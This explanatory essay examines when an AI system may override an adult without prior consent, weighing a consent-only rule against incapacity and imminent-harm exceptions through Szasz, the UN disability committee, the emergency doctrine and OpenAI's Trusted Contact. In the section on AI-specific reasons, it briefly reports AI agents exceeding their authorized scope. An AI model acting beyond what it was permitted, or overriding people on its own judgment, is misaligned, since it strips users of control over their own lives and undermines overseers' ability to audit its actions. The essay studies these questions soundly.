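# When an AI may override a person without prior consent: emergencies and the limits of a consent-only rule

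## What an override is, and what a consent-only rule requires

An AI system overrides a person when it acts against their stated wishes, or without asking them, in order to protect them. The system may act by itself, as when a car stops because its driver has collapsed, or the company behind it may act on its signal, as when a chatbot raises an alarm and an employee calls an ambulance. Doctors, lawyers and philosophers have long argued about when one person may override another. The question now arises for software because people bring their emergencies to it. NPR (2026) estimated from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT.

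There are three competing positions on when an AI may override a person. The consent-only rule forbids any override of an adult who has not given permission for it in advance, whatever the danger to that adult. The incapacity exception allows an override without such permission when the person cannot make the decision at the time. The imminent-harm exception allows this too, and also allows a system to override the present refusal of someone who can decide, if serious self-harm is about to happen. The last two are emergency exceptions, meaning rules that allow an override without prior permission under stated conditions of danger and urgency.

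### What counts as an override

Philosophers discuss such acts under the name of paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* counts an act as paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, is done without that person's consent, and is done only for that person's good. Consent is absent when a person refuses, and also when they do not know what is happening and so have neither agreed nor objected. An override can occur in either case. If a person agreed earlier but objects now, carrying out the earlier instruction is still an override because it goes against their present wish, though one could well deny that it is paternalistic.

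Most of what chatbots do about suicide is not an override. A chatbot that refuses to supply dangerous information withholds its own help and leaves the user free to do whatever he could do before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a father who does not trust one child with money leaves it to a sibling to spend in that child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so it is hard to find a liberty that the father has interfered with. Unwanted advice and helpline numbers also leave the decision with the user, who can ignore them. *Internal and External Paternalism* extends the definition to interference with a person's decision-making, which would include lying to steer a user away from harm but not openly persuading him.

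Repeating advice may be wise or merely irritating, but a chatbot that only talks takes no decision away from the user, however often it repeats itself. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. The audit used the bare models, without the extra safety layers that a consumer app may add. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down up to ten recommendations of outside help, and then changed the subject. Every conversation contained a recommendation, nearly always in the first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending help through an average of 0.01 refusals and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. In 27.4% of all conversations, the chatbot was still recommending help after the tenth refusal.

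The danger must also be to the person overridden. Threats to other people raise a different question, because the likely victim has not consented to the risk, and a company may treat the two differently. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) said that the company's reviewers might report to the police an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that the company was not reporting self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. Children are also excluded, because all three positions concern adults.

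### The ladder of interventions

Overrides differ in strength, and a rule could allow weaker ones while forbidding stronger ones. The mildest is to pause or end a conversation that the user wants to continue. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, reported that Google's policy for its Gemini chatbot was to answer prompts that indicated a high probability of self-harm with crisis resources and not continue the conversation. They also warned that cutting someone off in a crisis may do harm, so even the mildest override carries some risk.

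A stronger step is to alert a contact the user has chosen, as in the opt-in scheme described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). Alerting someone the user did not choose is stronger still, because it reveals a secret to someone who may be the last person the user would have told. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* leaves open the possibility of contacting others in some sensitive cases, in a passage mostly about bans for violence.

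Sending emergency services brings strangers to the person's door, some of them with legal powers. The 988 Lifeline, the national suicide and crisis line of the United States, has the most developed rules for doing so. Its guide to those rules, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, calls a dispatch involuntary when the person "has not agreed (or is medically unable to agree)" to it. This is close to the definition of an override, but it groups refusal with inability to agree, and the dispute over AI is largely about whether the two belong together. According to 988 Lifeline's *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers, texters and chatters*, fewer than two percent of calls involve emergency services, and the caller consents in over half of those dispatches, so fewer than one call in a hundred leads to an involuntary dispatch. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company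 that passed self-harm cases to the police.

In the strongest form of override, the machine takes physical control by steering the car or flying the aircraft. The person may feel the result before anyone has had time to object.

The order is only rough. A message to a violent husband could do more harm than a visit from paramedics, and someone with reason to fear the police may consider a dispatch worse than any automatic steering intervention.

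### Permission and refusal in advance

Prior authorization is explicit permission, given in advance by the person concerned, for a stated kind of override. For example, a woman who lives alone gives it when she sets her watch to call her sister if she falls and does not get up. Her permission covers only that call, so it does not allow the watch to send the police.

A Ulysses contract is an advance instruction to disregard one's own later refusal in specified circumstances. It is named after Homer's hero, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang. For example, a man with bipolar disorder might, while well, instruct his doctors to admit him to hospital in his next manic episode even if he refuses. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* recommends these documents for conditions in which a person's ability to decide comes and goes. *Opportunities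 and risks of self-binding directives* adds that the signer cannot revoke the document in the circumstances for which he wrote it. Ordinary prior authorization lacks this feature, so the woman with the watch can change her settings whenever she likes.

The consent-only rule accepts Ulysses contracts because the permission comes from the person, but these contracts put some strain on the idea of consent. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* identifies the main concern as how to be sure that the patient has really lost capacity when doctors act early in an episode. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes contracts that apply while the patient is most likely still legally competent. There, an earlier decision takes priority over a later one by the same competent person, and anyone who defends the contract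 on grounds of consent needs a reason to prefer the earlier decision.

An advance refusal is a decision, made ahead of time by a person with capacity, to reject a stated intervention even if life is at risk. An example is a dying man's written instruction that nobody is to restart his heart. *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry* explains that, in English law, an advance directive that is clearly established and fits the circumstances has the same standing as a competent adult's decision made at the time.

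Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information relevant to a particular decision and to communicate a choice. Capacity can differ from one decision to another, so a woman with early dementia may be able to decide whether she wants an ambulance but not whether to sell her house.

Soft paternalism permits interference with a self-harming choice only if the choice is not voluntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, sets the threshold at choices that are not "substantially voluntary". The standard example comes from John Stuart Mill: a soft paternalist would hold back a man about to step onto a damaged bridge until he knows of the damage, and would then let him cross. Hard paternalism permits interference with a voluntary and informed choice for the chooser's own good, so a hard paternalist might keep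 holding the man back after he says he knows.

The incapacity exception is a form of soft paternalism, but a narrower one than Mill's case suggests, because the man on the bridge has full capacity and lacks only a fact. The imminent-harm exception is hard paternalism when it is applied to a person who chooses voluntarily. Some of its supporters may believe that hardly anyone in a suicidal crisis does, in which case their view would still be soft paternalism.

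### Who decides, and whether they must

All three positions concern when an override is permissible, not whether anyone has a duty to carry it out. The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) creates such a duty for Lifeline counselors. They must first try to win the person's cooperation and look for the least invasive way to keep the person safe. If someone at imminent risk remains unwilling or unable to act, or an attempt is already under way, they must request a dispatch "with or without" consent. If the policy only permitted this, a counselor who thought a police car would make things worse could decline to request one.

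A duty to act is likely to lead AI companies to respond to weaker signs of an emergency, because they would answer for every emergency they missed. The legal duties so far do not require an override. As Nepal and colleagues note, California has required companion chatbots since January 2026 to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but a referral overrides nobody. A consent-only rule can also include a duty to act, because a user who has authorized an alert will count on it and would be let down if the company stayed silent.

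It also matters whether the model or a human decides. At OpenAI, trained reviewers check each case before ChatGPT notifies a chosen contact, and the company aims to finish the check within an hour. 988 Lifeline requires that counselors can reach a supervisor at all hours, and a supervisor reviews every dispatch afterwards, ideally within 72 hours. When a car's driver is unconscious, there are only seconds to act, so the designers must decide in advance what the software will do. The consent-only rule has to bind the company as well as the model. Otherwise the model could follow the rule by only raising a flag, and staff could then override the person.

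### Three test cases

In case A, a conscious adult tells a chatbot of a plan to end their life and has not authorized any override. In case B, a driver, pilot or watch wearer stops responding. In case C, an adult with capacity recorded a refusal of rescue before the danger arose.

| Case | Consent-only rule | Incapacity exception | Imminent-harm exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a plan, nothing authorized | No override | No override without evidence of incapacity | Override if the harm is imminent |
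| B: the user stops responding | Override only with prior authorization | Override | Override |
| C: a recorded refusal of rescue | No override | No override if the refusal is valid and fits the situation | Depends on whether the danger is self-harm |

In case A, the consent-only rule allows the chatbot to listen, ask about the user's safety, urge him to call someone and refuse to help with the plan, but it does not allow the chatbot to tell anyone else. When an NPR reporter asked ChatGPT what happens to a user at serious risk who has not set up a contact, it replied that it could not notify anyone.

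The incapacity exception usually gives the same answer, because common law presumes that adults are competent and distress alone does not rebut the presumption. But a soft paternalist may also interfere briefly to find out whether a choice is voluntary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches an argument that all of us, knowing that we are subject to depression, would agree to short-term interventions against suicide to check for it and try to cure it. Someone who accepts that argument holds a position close to the imminent-harm exception, at least for the first hours. That exception applies only when the harm is likely to come before anyone could consult the person or a slower remedy could work, so a plan for next month does not qualify. The 988 Lifeline similarly looks for a very short time between the person's present state and actions that could lead to suicide.

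Both exceptions clearly permit the override in Case B, much as the emergency doctrine in medical law permits a doctor to treat an unconscious patient. Under the consent-only rule, the answer depends on what the user did beforehand. An owner who read about the function and switched it on has authorized it, but someone who borrowed the car that morning has not, so on a strict reading the car must not intervene. The case assumes an empty road. On a busy one, the safety of other people would be reason enough to stop the car, and all three positions would agree.

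In case C, the consent-only rule forbids an override with or without the written refusal, because the person has not given permission. Under the incapacity exception, the outcome depends on the refusal, because the person cannot decide now but has already decided. The remaining questions are whether the document is genuine and whether it covers this event. For example, a refusal written with terminal cancer in mind may not have been meant for a fall from a ladder.

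Under the imminent-harm exception, whether a refusal recorded in advance stands depends on the danger. The exception adds only a power to act against self-harm, so the refusal stands if the danger is a heart attack. If the person wrote the refusal to keep others from stopping a suicide, the exception in its plain form overrides it. If the exception can override a refusal made this minute, there is no obvious reason it should not override one made last year. A supporter could exempt recorded refusals, but then anyone could avoid the exception by writing one beforehand.

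## The case for requiring prior authorization

Supporters of the consent-only rule hold that an adult has the right to run her own life, and that other people's fear for her safety does not give them authority over it. They first developed this argument for psychiatric hospitals, where overriding a patient means confining her to a locked ward.

### Szasz's psychiatric will

Thomas Szasz, an American psychiatry professor who wrote *The Myth of Mental Illness*, wanted to abolish involuntary treatment. In *The psychiatric will*, Szasz (1982) proposed a document that would let a competent adult request or forbid coercive psychiatric treatment in advance. He compared it to a living will, which people use to refuse life support in advance.

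Szasz's closest precedent was the Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. In *Psychiatric Self-Defense*, a Reason magazine article on the same idea, he explained that American courts had tended to accept such refusals from conscious, rational adults even when death would follow. He relied on a 1964 opinion in which the judge Warren Burger wrote that the right to be let alone covers foolish and even absurd ideas as well as sensible ones. If Burger was right, a doctor cannot override a refusal just because the doctor considers it unwise. Szasz then asked on what grounds anyone could deny a competent adult the same right over future psychiatric treatment.

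Szasz considered two defaults for people who have not written a psychiatric will. Under the weaker one, psychiatrists could go on coercing them, and anyone who objected would have to write a will, if necessary after recovering from a first episode. Under the stronger one, which is the consent-only rule applied to psychiatry, nobody could coerce an adult who had not asked for it in advance. Szasz found the stronger default more attractive in theory, since people need no document to be free from forced religion, but he expected the public and its representatives to prefer the weaker one.

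A will could also authorize some treatments and forbid others, such as allowing confinement but not drugs, or the reverse. Szasz thought the will would protect psychiatrists too, because they risked a lawsuit whether they confined a patient or let him go.

Later experience supports him in part. *Psychiatric Advance Directives* (Scholten, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2019) reviewed studies of these directives from the United States, Britain and India, and none of the 402 directives refused all psychiatric treatment. In one study of 136 directives, 89 percent agreed in advance to admission to at least one hospital, and about 62 percent ruled out particular hospitals. Many writers already had close ties to psychiatric services, which may have made them more favourable to treatment. But the pattern held in 55 directives from a Scottish tribunal, where one would expect more conflict and refusals.

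These figures are evidence against the fear that people would use a psychiatric will to refuse all treatment. They also make it harder to treat the lack of a directive as a refusal. In a survey of 1,011 patients in five American cities, between 66 and 77 percent said they would want to write a directive if someone helped them, but only between 4 and 13 percent had one. Most of those without a directive had apparently not decided against treatment or anything else.

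Szasz could reply that a default can settle who has to act first without guessing what people want, and that he put that burden on the side with the power to confine. This reply is persuasive for a locked ward, and for a police visit that might end in one. It is less persuasive for a text message to someone's sister, because he based the stronger default on the loss of liberty that confinement brings.

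Some countries have adopted parts of the weaker version. Scholten and colleagues described German law as allowing doctors to treat a patient involuntarily only in ways compatible with the patient's directive. According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, Swiss law lets competent adults refuse treatment in advance, even if the refusal might lead to self-harm, except in cases of involuntary commitment.

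### The disability-rights argument

Disability-rights advocates argue for a similar rule on grounds of equality. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities guarantees disabled people equal recognition before the law, and the convention had 177 ratifications by 2019. *General comment No. 1* (2014), by the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, gives the most demanding reading of what the article requires of governments.

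The committee distinguishes legal capacity from mental capacity. Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and duties and to exercise them, for example by signing a lease or refusing an operation. Mental capacity means a person's decision-making skills. The committee holds that everyone has legal capacity by being human, so weak decision-making skills never justify taking it away.

The committee therefore rejects three common grounds for deciding that someone may not choose for himself: his diagnosis, the bad consequences of his choice, and his poor grasp of the relevant information. The incapacity exception depends on the third, known as the functional test. The committee objects that assessors apply this test in a discriminatory way to disabled people. A man with schizophrenia who refuses surgery, for instance, may have to prove that he understands the decision, while a neighbour without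 a diagnosis can refuse the same surgery without being tested. The committee also objects that assessors claim to know the inner workings of another person's mind.

From this the committee concludes that governments must abolish forced psychiatric treatment and substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides for a person. It applies this "at all times, including in crisis situations". Its 2014 text listed three features of a substitute regime, joined by "and": the law removes a person's legal capacity, even for one decision; someone else can appoint the decision-maker, even against the person's will; and the decision-maker follows the person's supposed objective best interests. The *General comment No. 1 Corrigendum* (2018) changed "and" to "or", so any one of these is enough. An incapacity exception written into law would arguably have the first feature, because it would take a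 single decision away from the user.

The convention binds governments rather than companies, but the UN Committee also wants governments to stop private parties from interfering with people's legal capacity. Governments must offer support, such as a trusted helper or an advocate, to people who have difficulty making decisions, and those people may turn it down.

When nobody can find out what a person wants, even after serious efforts, the committee replaces the usual test of best interests with "the best interpretation of will and preferences". If paramedics find a Jehovah's Witness unconscious, they would give her blood if they followed her medical best interests, but probably not if they followed the best interpretation of what she wants. If a driver collapses at the wheel and nobody knows anything about him, the best interpretation is probably that he would want the car to stop, since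 most people want to survive such an event. The committee is more permissive here than the consent-only rule, because it would allow a rescue that the driver never authorized.

The new standard is vague. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’*, notes that the committee gave little guidance on it, and that people sometimes treat "best" as meaning "true", which he rejects. The difference could matter for AI. If the best interpretation were just the most accurate one, a company holding years of a user's conversations might claim to be the best judge of what she wants. If accuracy is not enough, the company would also have to justify being the one to interpret her.

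The committee's suspicion of substitute decisions has historical grounds. *An end to coercion* cites documented abuses under such regimes, from the psychiatric suppression of political dissent to the sexual and physical abuse of patients. Adding a requirement of danger would not satisfy every critic. *Mental health law and the UN Convention* quotes the UN human rights office as considering detention unlawful if it is based on a disability combined with dangerousness. An imminent-harm exception based only on danger, and applied to everyone, would be less open to this objection, but in practice it might still be used mostly on people with psychiatric disabilities.

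### The critics' reply

Many psychiatrists and ethicists think the committee went too far. Freeman and colleagues argue in *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights* (2015) that the committee's reading threatens disabled people's rights to health, justice, liberty and life, and may increase stigma. They attribute these problems to the claim that everyone has legal capacity at all times, whatever their mental state. UN bodies also disagree. According to Scholten and colleagues, the Human Rights Committee does not support an absolute ban on substitute decisions and involuntary treatment.

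Scholten and Gather (2018), in *Adverse consequences of article 12 of the UN Convention*, argue that the committee's reading harms people with mental disabilities. In a summary of their argument, *Conflicting Interpretations or Conflicting Opinions?* (2017), they describe the substitute's task as choosing what the patient would have chosen if competent. A substitute who does this does not impose an outsider's idea of what is good for the patient. The committee's change from "and" to "or" makes this defence harder to make, because a regime can now fail on the first criterion alone.

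Scholten and colleagues set out an alternative that keeps the test of capacity, but doctors first help the patient to decide. They assess capacity only afterwards, in a structured conversation of 20 to 30 minutes. If the patient still cannot decide, a substitute decision-maker follows the advance directive, then earlier stated preferences, then the patient's values, and uses medical best interests only if none of these is available. A clear refusal in the directive stands even when others think it bad for the patient. The alternative does not allow doctors to override someone merely because he has a mental disorder and seems dangerous.

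Scholten and colleagues' strongest objection is that the committee's view defeats the advance planning it recommends. They imagine Daniel, a young man with schizophrenia, who writes in an advance directive while well that a low dose of certain newer drugs works best for him. In his next psychotic episode, he refuses all medication because he believes the psychiatrist wants to poison him. If his present wishes always prevail, his refusal revokes the directive just when he needs it. The committee would let Daniel specify in the directive when it takes effect. Scholten and colleagues doubt that this works, because it is hard to explain on the committee's own principles why his refusal would not still revoke the directive.

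The objection shows that supporters of prior authorization disagree about whether earlier consent can override a present refusal. Szasz would let people authorize their own later coercion, in effect a Ulysses contract, whereas the UN bodies that Scholten and colleagues discuss treat a present refusal as a change of mind. A company that offers advance permission has to choose between these positions. The critics have the stronger argument about Daniel, but it relies on a trained professional spending half an hour with him. A chatbot's inference from a few messages is a much weaker basis for judging that someone cannot decide.

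### Reasons specific to AI

One could allow a nurse or a friend, but not an AI, to act without permission in an emergency. The reasons for treating them differently concern scale, surveillance, the interests of companies, and control over the AI.

An AI system's errors repeat across millions of users. A counselor who mistakes a dark joke for a plan alarms one household, but a model with the same weakness will misread everyone who jokes that way. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If the company wrongly alerted somebody about one in a thousand of the roughly one million who discuss suicide or self-harm, it would make about 1,000 unwanted disclosures every week. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026), the legal scholar Anat Lior expects many false alarms because AI companies hold the private conversations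 of millions, while a therapist has a limited number of patients.

Scale also multiplies the effects of inaction, since a company that never intervenes makes the same choice for every user in danger. A company can also correct a faulty model for everyone at once, and human reviewers may catch the model's systematic mistakes. Prior authorization does not make the model more accurate, but it limits false alerts to users who accepted that risk when they asked for alerts. The argument from scale therefore supports requiring consent to some extent, and supports careful testing at least as much.

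To find emergencies among people who have not enrolled, a company must also examine what they write. After OpenAI described its review of violent threats in August 2025, heise online asked whether it scanned all conversations (*OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*). Better detection may require remembering conversations for longer. OpenAI has tested "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so a small part of their content may be wrong. Lior warns that a broad duty to intervene could push companies into surveillance and let governments misuse the results. Users who know about the monitoring may also confide less.

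The consent-only rule would limit what happens after a conversation is scanned, such as whether an employee reads it and whether a relative hears about it. It would not stop the scanning itself, which would need a separate limit on monitoring. OpenAI already runs automated checks on users' content for signs of violence and other violations, and a chatbot has to recognise suicidal talk just to offer a helpline number. Lior suggests that companies would probably make conversations inaccessible unless a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) has flagged them.

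The company also has its own interests, and may raise too many alarms because it fears blame for a death, or too few because it fears losing customers who value privacy. Users and their families have sued several AI companies, and the OpenAI post that promised the Trusted Contact feature also reported that a court had combined a number of mental-health cases against the company in California. On the day the feature launched, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Rolls Out ‘Trusted Contact’ Feature as Safety Measure* (2026) reported another suit, by families of victims of a Canadian school shooting. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* reports that experts see court rulings as the most effective pressure on technology companies while federal regulation is lacking. Safeguards designed under this pressure may protect the company more than the user.

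Consent does not remove these interests. A company could bury the permission in its terms of service, or blame a user who died for never having switched the feature on. Inaction can also suit a company. Lior describes a lawsuit against Google in which a father alleges that the company's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks and that Google never restricted it. Hospitals and therapists fear lawsuits too, and Szasz offered his will partly as a contract to protect both sides. Explicit permission can likewise protect both the user and the company, if the company asks for it separately and in plain words. But a company's mixed motives are also a reason for outside supervision, which could apply to an emergency exception too.

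The remaining reason for requiring prior authorization is that it makes a system easier to hold to its limits. Under a consent-only rule, an auditor can check whether the user gave permission for that kind of act. If the system may also act on its own view of the danger, the auditor has to judge whether that view was reasonable, and a system that oversteps will often have a plausible justification. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had gone beyond their authorized scope.

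The argument for requiring prior authorization is a good one against telling a model to do whatever it thinks best in an emergency, but it is weaker against a written exception. If a developer instructs a model to alert a human reviewer under stated conditions, the model acts within its authority when it does so, and an auditor can check the conditions. The developer sets these limits and could keep them strict without asking the user for anything. The argument is stronger when the conditions are vague, because the model must then judge for itself whether they apply.

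### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI's Trusted Contact, launched on May 7, 2026, is an example of the consent-only rule. An adult nominates one other adult in ChatGPT's settings. The nominee receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If the nominee declines, the user can choose someone else, and the feature stays inactive until somebody accepts. Both the user and the contact must therefore consent. It makes sense to ask the contact, who may one day receive a frightening message and have to decide what to do.

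Once the feature is active, automated systems look for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern. When they find it, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify her contact, encourages her to get in touch with him first and suggests ways to begin. OpenAI's reviewers then check the case. If they agree that the concern may be serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a brief email, text message or app notification. The message says that self-harm came up in a potentially worrying way, asks him to check in and links to advice on how to talk about it, but includes no transcript or details of the chat.

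The warning gives the user a chance to correct a misunderstanding before anyone outside the company hears of it. If she calls the contact herself, she can tell him on her own terms, and OpenAI's message adds little. The warning may also prompt her to remove the contact, which users can do at any time. OpenAI's announcement leaves unclear whether removing him then would stop a message already under review. If it would, OpenAI has sided with the UN bodies against Szasz, because the user cannot make her earlier consent binding if she later changes her mind.

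The user authorizes only one kind of message to one person. Her authorization does not cover calling an ambulance if that contact is asleep. She also consents to a threshold she cannot inspect, because the company's systems and reviewers decide what counts as a serious concern. The scheme protects only people who thought to set it up.

### What companies do without permission

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases to the police. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported the same position a week later. OpenAI made an exception for minors. According to *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user*, if a young user showed signs of distress, the company would try to reach the parents, and if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities.

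For adults, the August 2025 statement probably still holds. OpenAI neither repeated nor withdrew it in its posts of February, April and May 2026. In the April post, OpenAI described police referrals only for harm to others. For the most serious cases of self-harm, it wrote that ChatGPT directs people to seek emergency help, which leaves the user to decide whether to call. However, the August statement covered only what OpenAI was "currently" doing, so the company could change its practice without contradicting anything it has published.

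Google's published approach also relies on offering help. KQED reported in April 2026 that Google's Gemini chatbot shows a "Help is available" feature when a conversation suggests a crisis, and that the option to contact professionals stays visible for the rest of the conversation. This differs from the policy Saltz and Leibowicz described, under which Gemini would give crisis resources and not continue the conversation. Google may have softened its approach, or the two descriptions may apply to different levels of risk.

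Less is public about Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots. KQED mentions only that the company had adjusted its mental-health guardrails over the previous year and a half. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that reported self-harm cases to the police. As far as these sources show, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all follow something close to the consent-only rule for adults who endanger only themselves. OpenAI gave respect for privacy as its reason, but a company might also hold back for fear of lawsuits over false alarms.

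### Why threats to others are different

OpenAI does not ask for consent when a user seems about to attack someone else. Automated systems flag the conversation and trained staff read it in context. The more serious cases are investigated further, with advice from mental-health and behavioural experts. If the company finds an imminent and credible risk to others, it notifies the police. OpenAI describes its criteria as flexible, because a user may be dangerous without naming the target, the means and the time.

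American law has long treated threats to other people differently. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. Lior counts 29 states that now require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 that permit it and four that recognise no such duty. She considers extending the duty to AI companies and discusses a case from British Columbia. OpenAI suspended a young woman's account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, because it saw no evidence of an immediate risk to others. In February 2026 the woman carried out a mass shooting in which nine people died, including herself.

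A supporter of the consent-only rule can defend the difference on principle, because the rule rests on a person's authority over her own life. A man who plans to shoot his colleagues has no authority over their lives, so his refusal alone cannot rule out a police referral meant to protect them.

Privacy alone cannot justify treating a user who describes a planned attack differently from one who describes a planned suicide, because the two conversations are equally private. The company must also hold that danger to others outweighs privacy but danger to oneself does not. That claim depends on the argument that people have authority over their own lives, which is strongest when the suicidal user is able to decide. If he is delirious or psychotic, the other side disputes that he has this authority.

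Lior would consider a duty to act on self-harm as well, perhaps by warning the authorities or designated relatives. She suggests that adults might need to name an emergency contact when they use a chatbot. A company could ask every new user to name one or decline, which would respect the consent-only rule while leaving fewer people with their wishes unstated by accident.

Anyone who accepts police referrals for violence has to be somewhat less confident in the AI-specific arguments for consent. Whether a model screens for violence or self-harm, its errors can repeat across millions of users, and so can the harm from monitoring and from self-interested decisions by the company. Violence is hard to predict even for trained therapists, as Lior stresses, and a wrongly reported user may find armed police at his door. If these risks do not rule out referrals to protect other people, they cannot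 by themselves rule out referrals to protect the user. They weigh more heavily in self-harm cases only if an override would do less good there, or if the user's own refusal counts against it.

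## The case for acting when a person cannot decide

A driver who has collapsed at the wheel has neither consented to an override nor refused one, so there is no refusal to count against it. Doctors regularly treat people in this condition without prior authorization under what lawyers call the emergency doctrine, the main precedent for the incapacity exception. Supporters of a consent-only rule for AI have to show either that doctors are wrong to rely on this doctrine or that an AI differs from a doctor in some relevant way.

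### The emergency doctrine, condition by condition

Judges usually state the doctrine as an exception to a strict rule. In *Schloendorff v Society of N.Y. Hosp* (1914), a patient said she had agreed to an examination under ether but had forbidden any operation. A surgeon removed a tumor while she was unconscious. Judge Benjamin Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals wrote that every adult of sound mind has a right to decide what happens to her own body, and that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. He allowed one exception, for emergencies in which the patient is unconscious and the surgeon must operate before anyone can obtain consent.

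The patient still lost because she had sued the hospital, and the court held only the surgeons responsible. *The Craze for Legal Proceedings* (2025) reports that scholars have questioned whether the case deserves its fame as a symbol of patients' self-determination. But other judges adopted Cardozo's rule, and courts and legislators have since worked out what his exception requires.

First, the patient must be unable to decide. Unconsciousness is the clearest case, but in *Malette v. Shulman* (1990) the Ontario Court of Appeal also included people too ill to give or withhold consent. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, even a temporary one, leaves her without any one of the abilities needed to make the decision, such as retaining what she is told.

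The Act also presumes that a person has capacity unless the evidence makes incapacity more likely than not. An unwise decision does not by itself show incapacity, and neither does a person's age or appearance. Others must take all practicable steps to help a person decide before concluding that she cannot.

A patient may fail such a test and still protest. LSU Law Center's *When Does the Emergency Exception Apply?* describes *Miller v. Rhode Island Hospital* (1993), in which hospital staff restrained and sedated a patient, carried out a procedure, and later faced a lawsuit for battery. The Rhode Island Supreme Court accepted the emergency exception as a defence. LSU Law Center adds that drunk patients often fight an examination. The exception therefore covers some people who are refusing treatment, and whether it is right to override them depends on whether the finding of incapacity is correct.

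Second, there must be no time to obtain consent. Under the test the Ontario court quoted from Prosser and Keeton, a leading textbook on injury law, waiting for consent must expose the patient to a risk of death or serious injury that prompt action would avoid. There must also be nobody available with legal authority to decide for the patient. Whether a case is an emergency therefore depends on how soon the harm will come and how soon someone can get an answer. If a woman has fainted but is breathing normally, the doctor can wait, because she may be able to answer in a minute.

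The danger must also be serious enough to justify the intrusion. Under *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a D.C. Circuit case about what doctors must tell their patients, the harm from not treating must be imminent and must outweigh any harm the treatment threatens (quoted in Lee's teaching handout, *Informed Consent*).

American lawyers also rely on the Restatement of Torts, a summary of injury law by the American Law Institute. Simons, who led the drafting of its third edition, reproduces a 2017 draft in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*. Under the draft, a rescuer must reasonably believe that the danger to life or health "substantially" outweighs the person's interest in avoiding the intrusion. In Simons's example, a man who tackles a pedestrian out of the path of a car and breaks the pedestrian's arm is not liable.

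The fourth condition is that the rescuer knows of no refusal. Under section 892D of the Restatement's second edition, he may act only if he has no reason to believe that the person would decline, but he does not need evidence that she would agree. The textbook's test is slightly stricter because it also requires that a reasonable person would consent and that this patient probably would.

Finally, the doctor may do only what cannot wait. The *Schloendorff* opinion contains no indication that the surgeon had to remove the tumor before the patient woke up and could be asked. In *Re F* (1990), a decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, Lord Goff wrote that a doctor treating a temporarily unconscious patient should do no more than is reasonably required before the patient recovers. If a person will never be able to decide, waiting achieves nothing, so carers may also provide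 routine treatment and everyday help.

Judges developed these rules largely without legislation. According to the Legal Action Group, a British legal charity, the common law governed most English treatment and care decisions before the Mental Capacity Act. Section 5 of the Act now protects people who provide care or treatment, whether or not there is an emergency. They must take reasonable steps to find out whether the person lacks capacity, and reasonably believe that she does and that what they are doing is in her best interests. They are then in the same legal position as if she had consented, though they remain liable for negligence. Any restraint must also be necessary to prevent harm to her and proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm.

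According to the official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, this protection extends to claims for breach of confidence. That matters for AI because a chatbot that alerts a user's sister reveals a secret without touching anyone. It is an open question whether a court would accept a software company's alert as an act of care.

### When a written refusal defeats the exception

*Malette v. Shulman* clearly illustrates how a known refusal works. In June 1979, an ambulance brought Georgette Malette, aged 57, to a small hospital in northern Ontario. She was unconscious and bleeding heavily after a car crash that had killed her husband. A nurse found a signed card in Malette's purse identifying her as a Jehovah's Witness. In it, she refused blood under any circumstances, accepted alternatives such as saline, and stated that she fully realized the implications. The card was undated and unwitnessed.

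Dr. David Shulman knew about the card. He first gave Malette fluids that contained no blood, but her condition worsened and he decided that only transfusions would save her. Her daughter arrived about three hours after the transfusions began, objected, and signed a document prohibiting them, but he continued. Malette recovered well and sued him. The trial judge found that he had acted competently and might have saved her life, but still awarded her $20,000 for battery. The appeal court upheld the award.

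The appeal court reasoned that the emergency doctrine lets a doctor treat a patient without consent because he can assume that she, as a reasonable person, would want help if she could speak. A doctor who knows that she has refused cannot assume this, so the doctrine gives him no authority to treat her. An advance refusal therefore has the same force as one spoken during the emergency.

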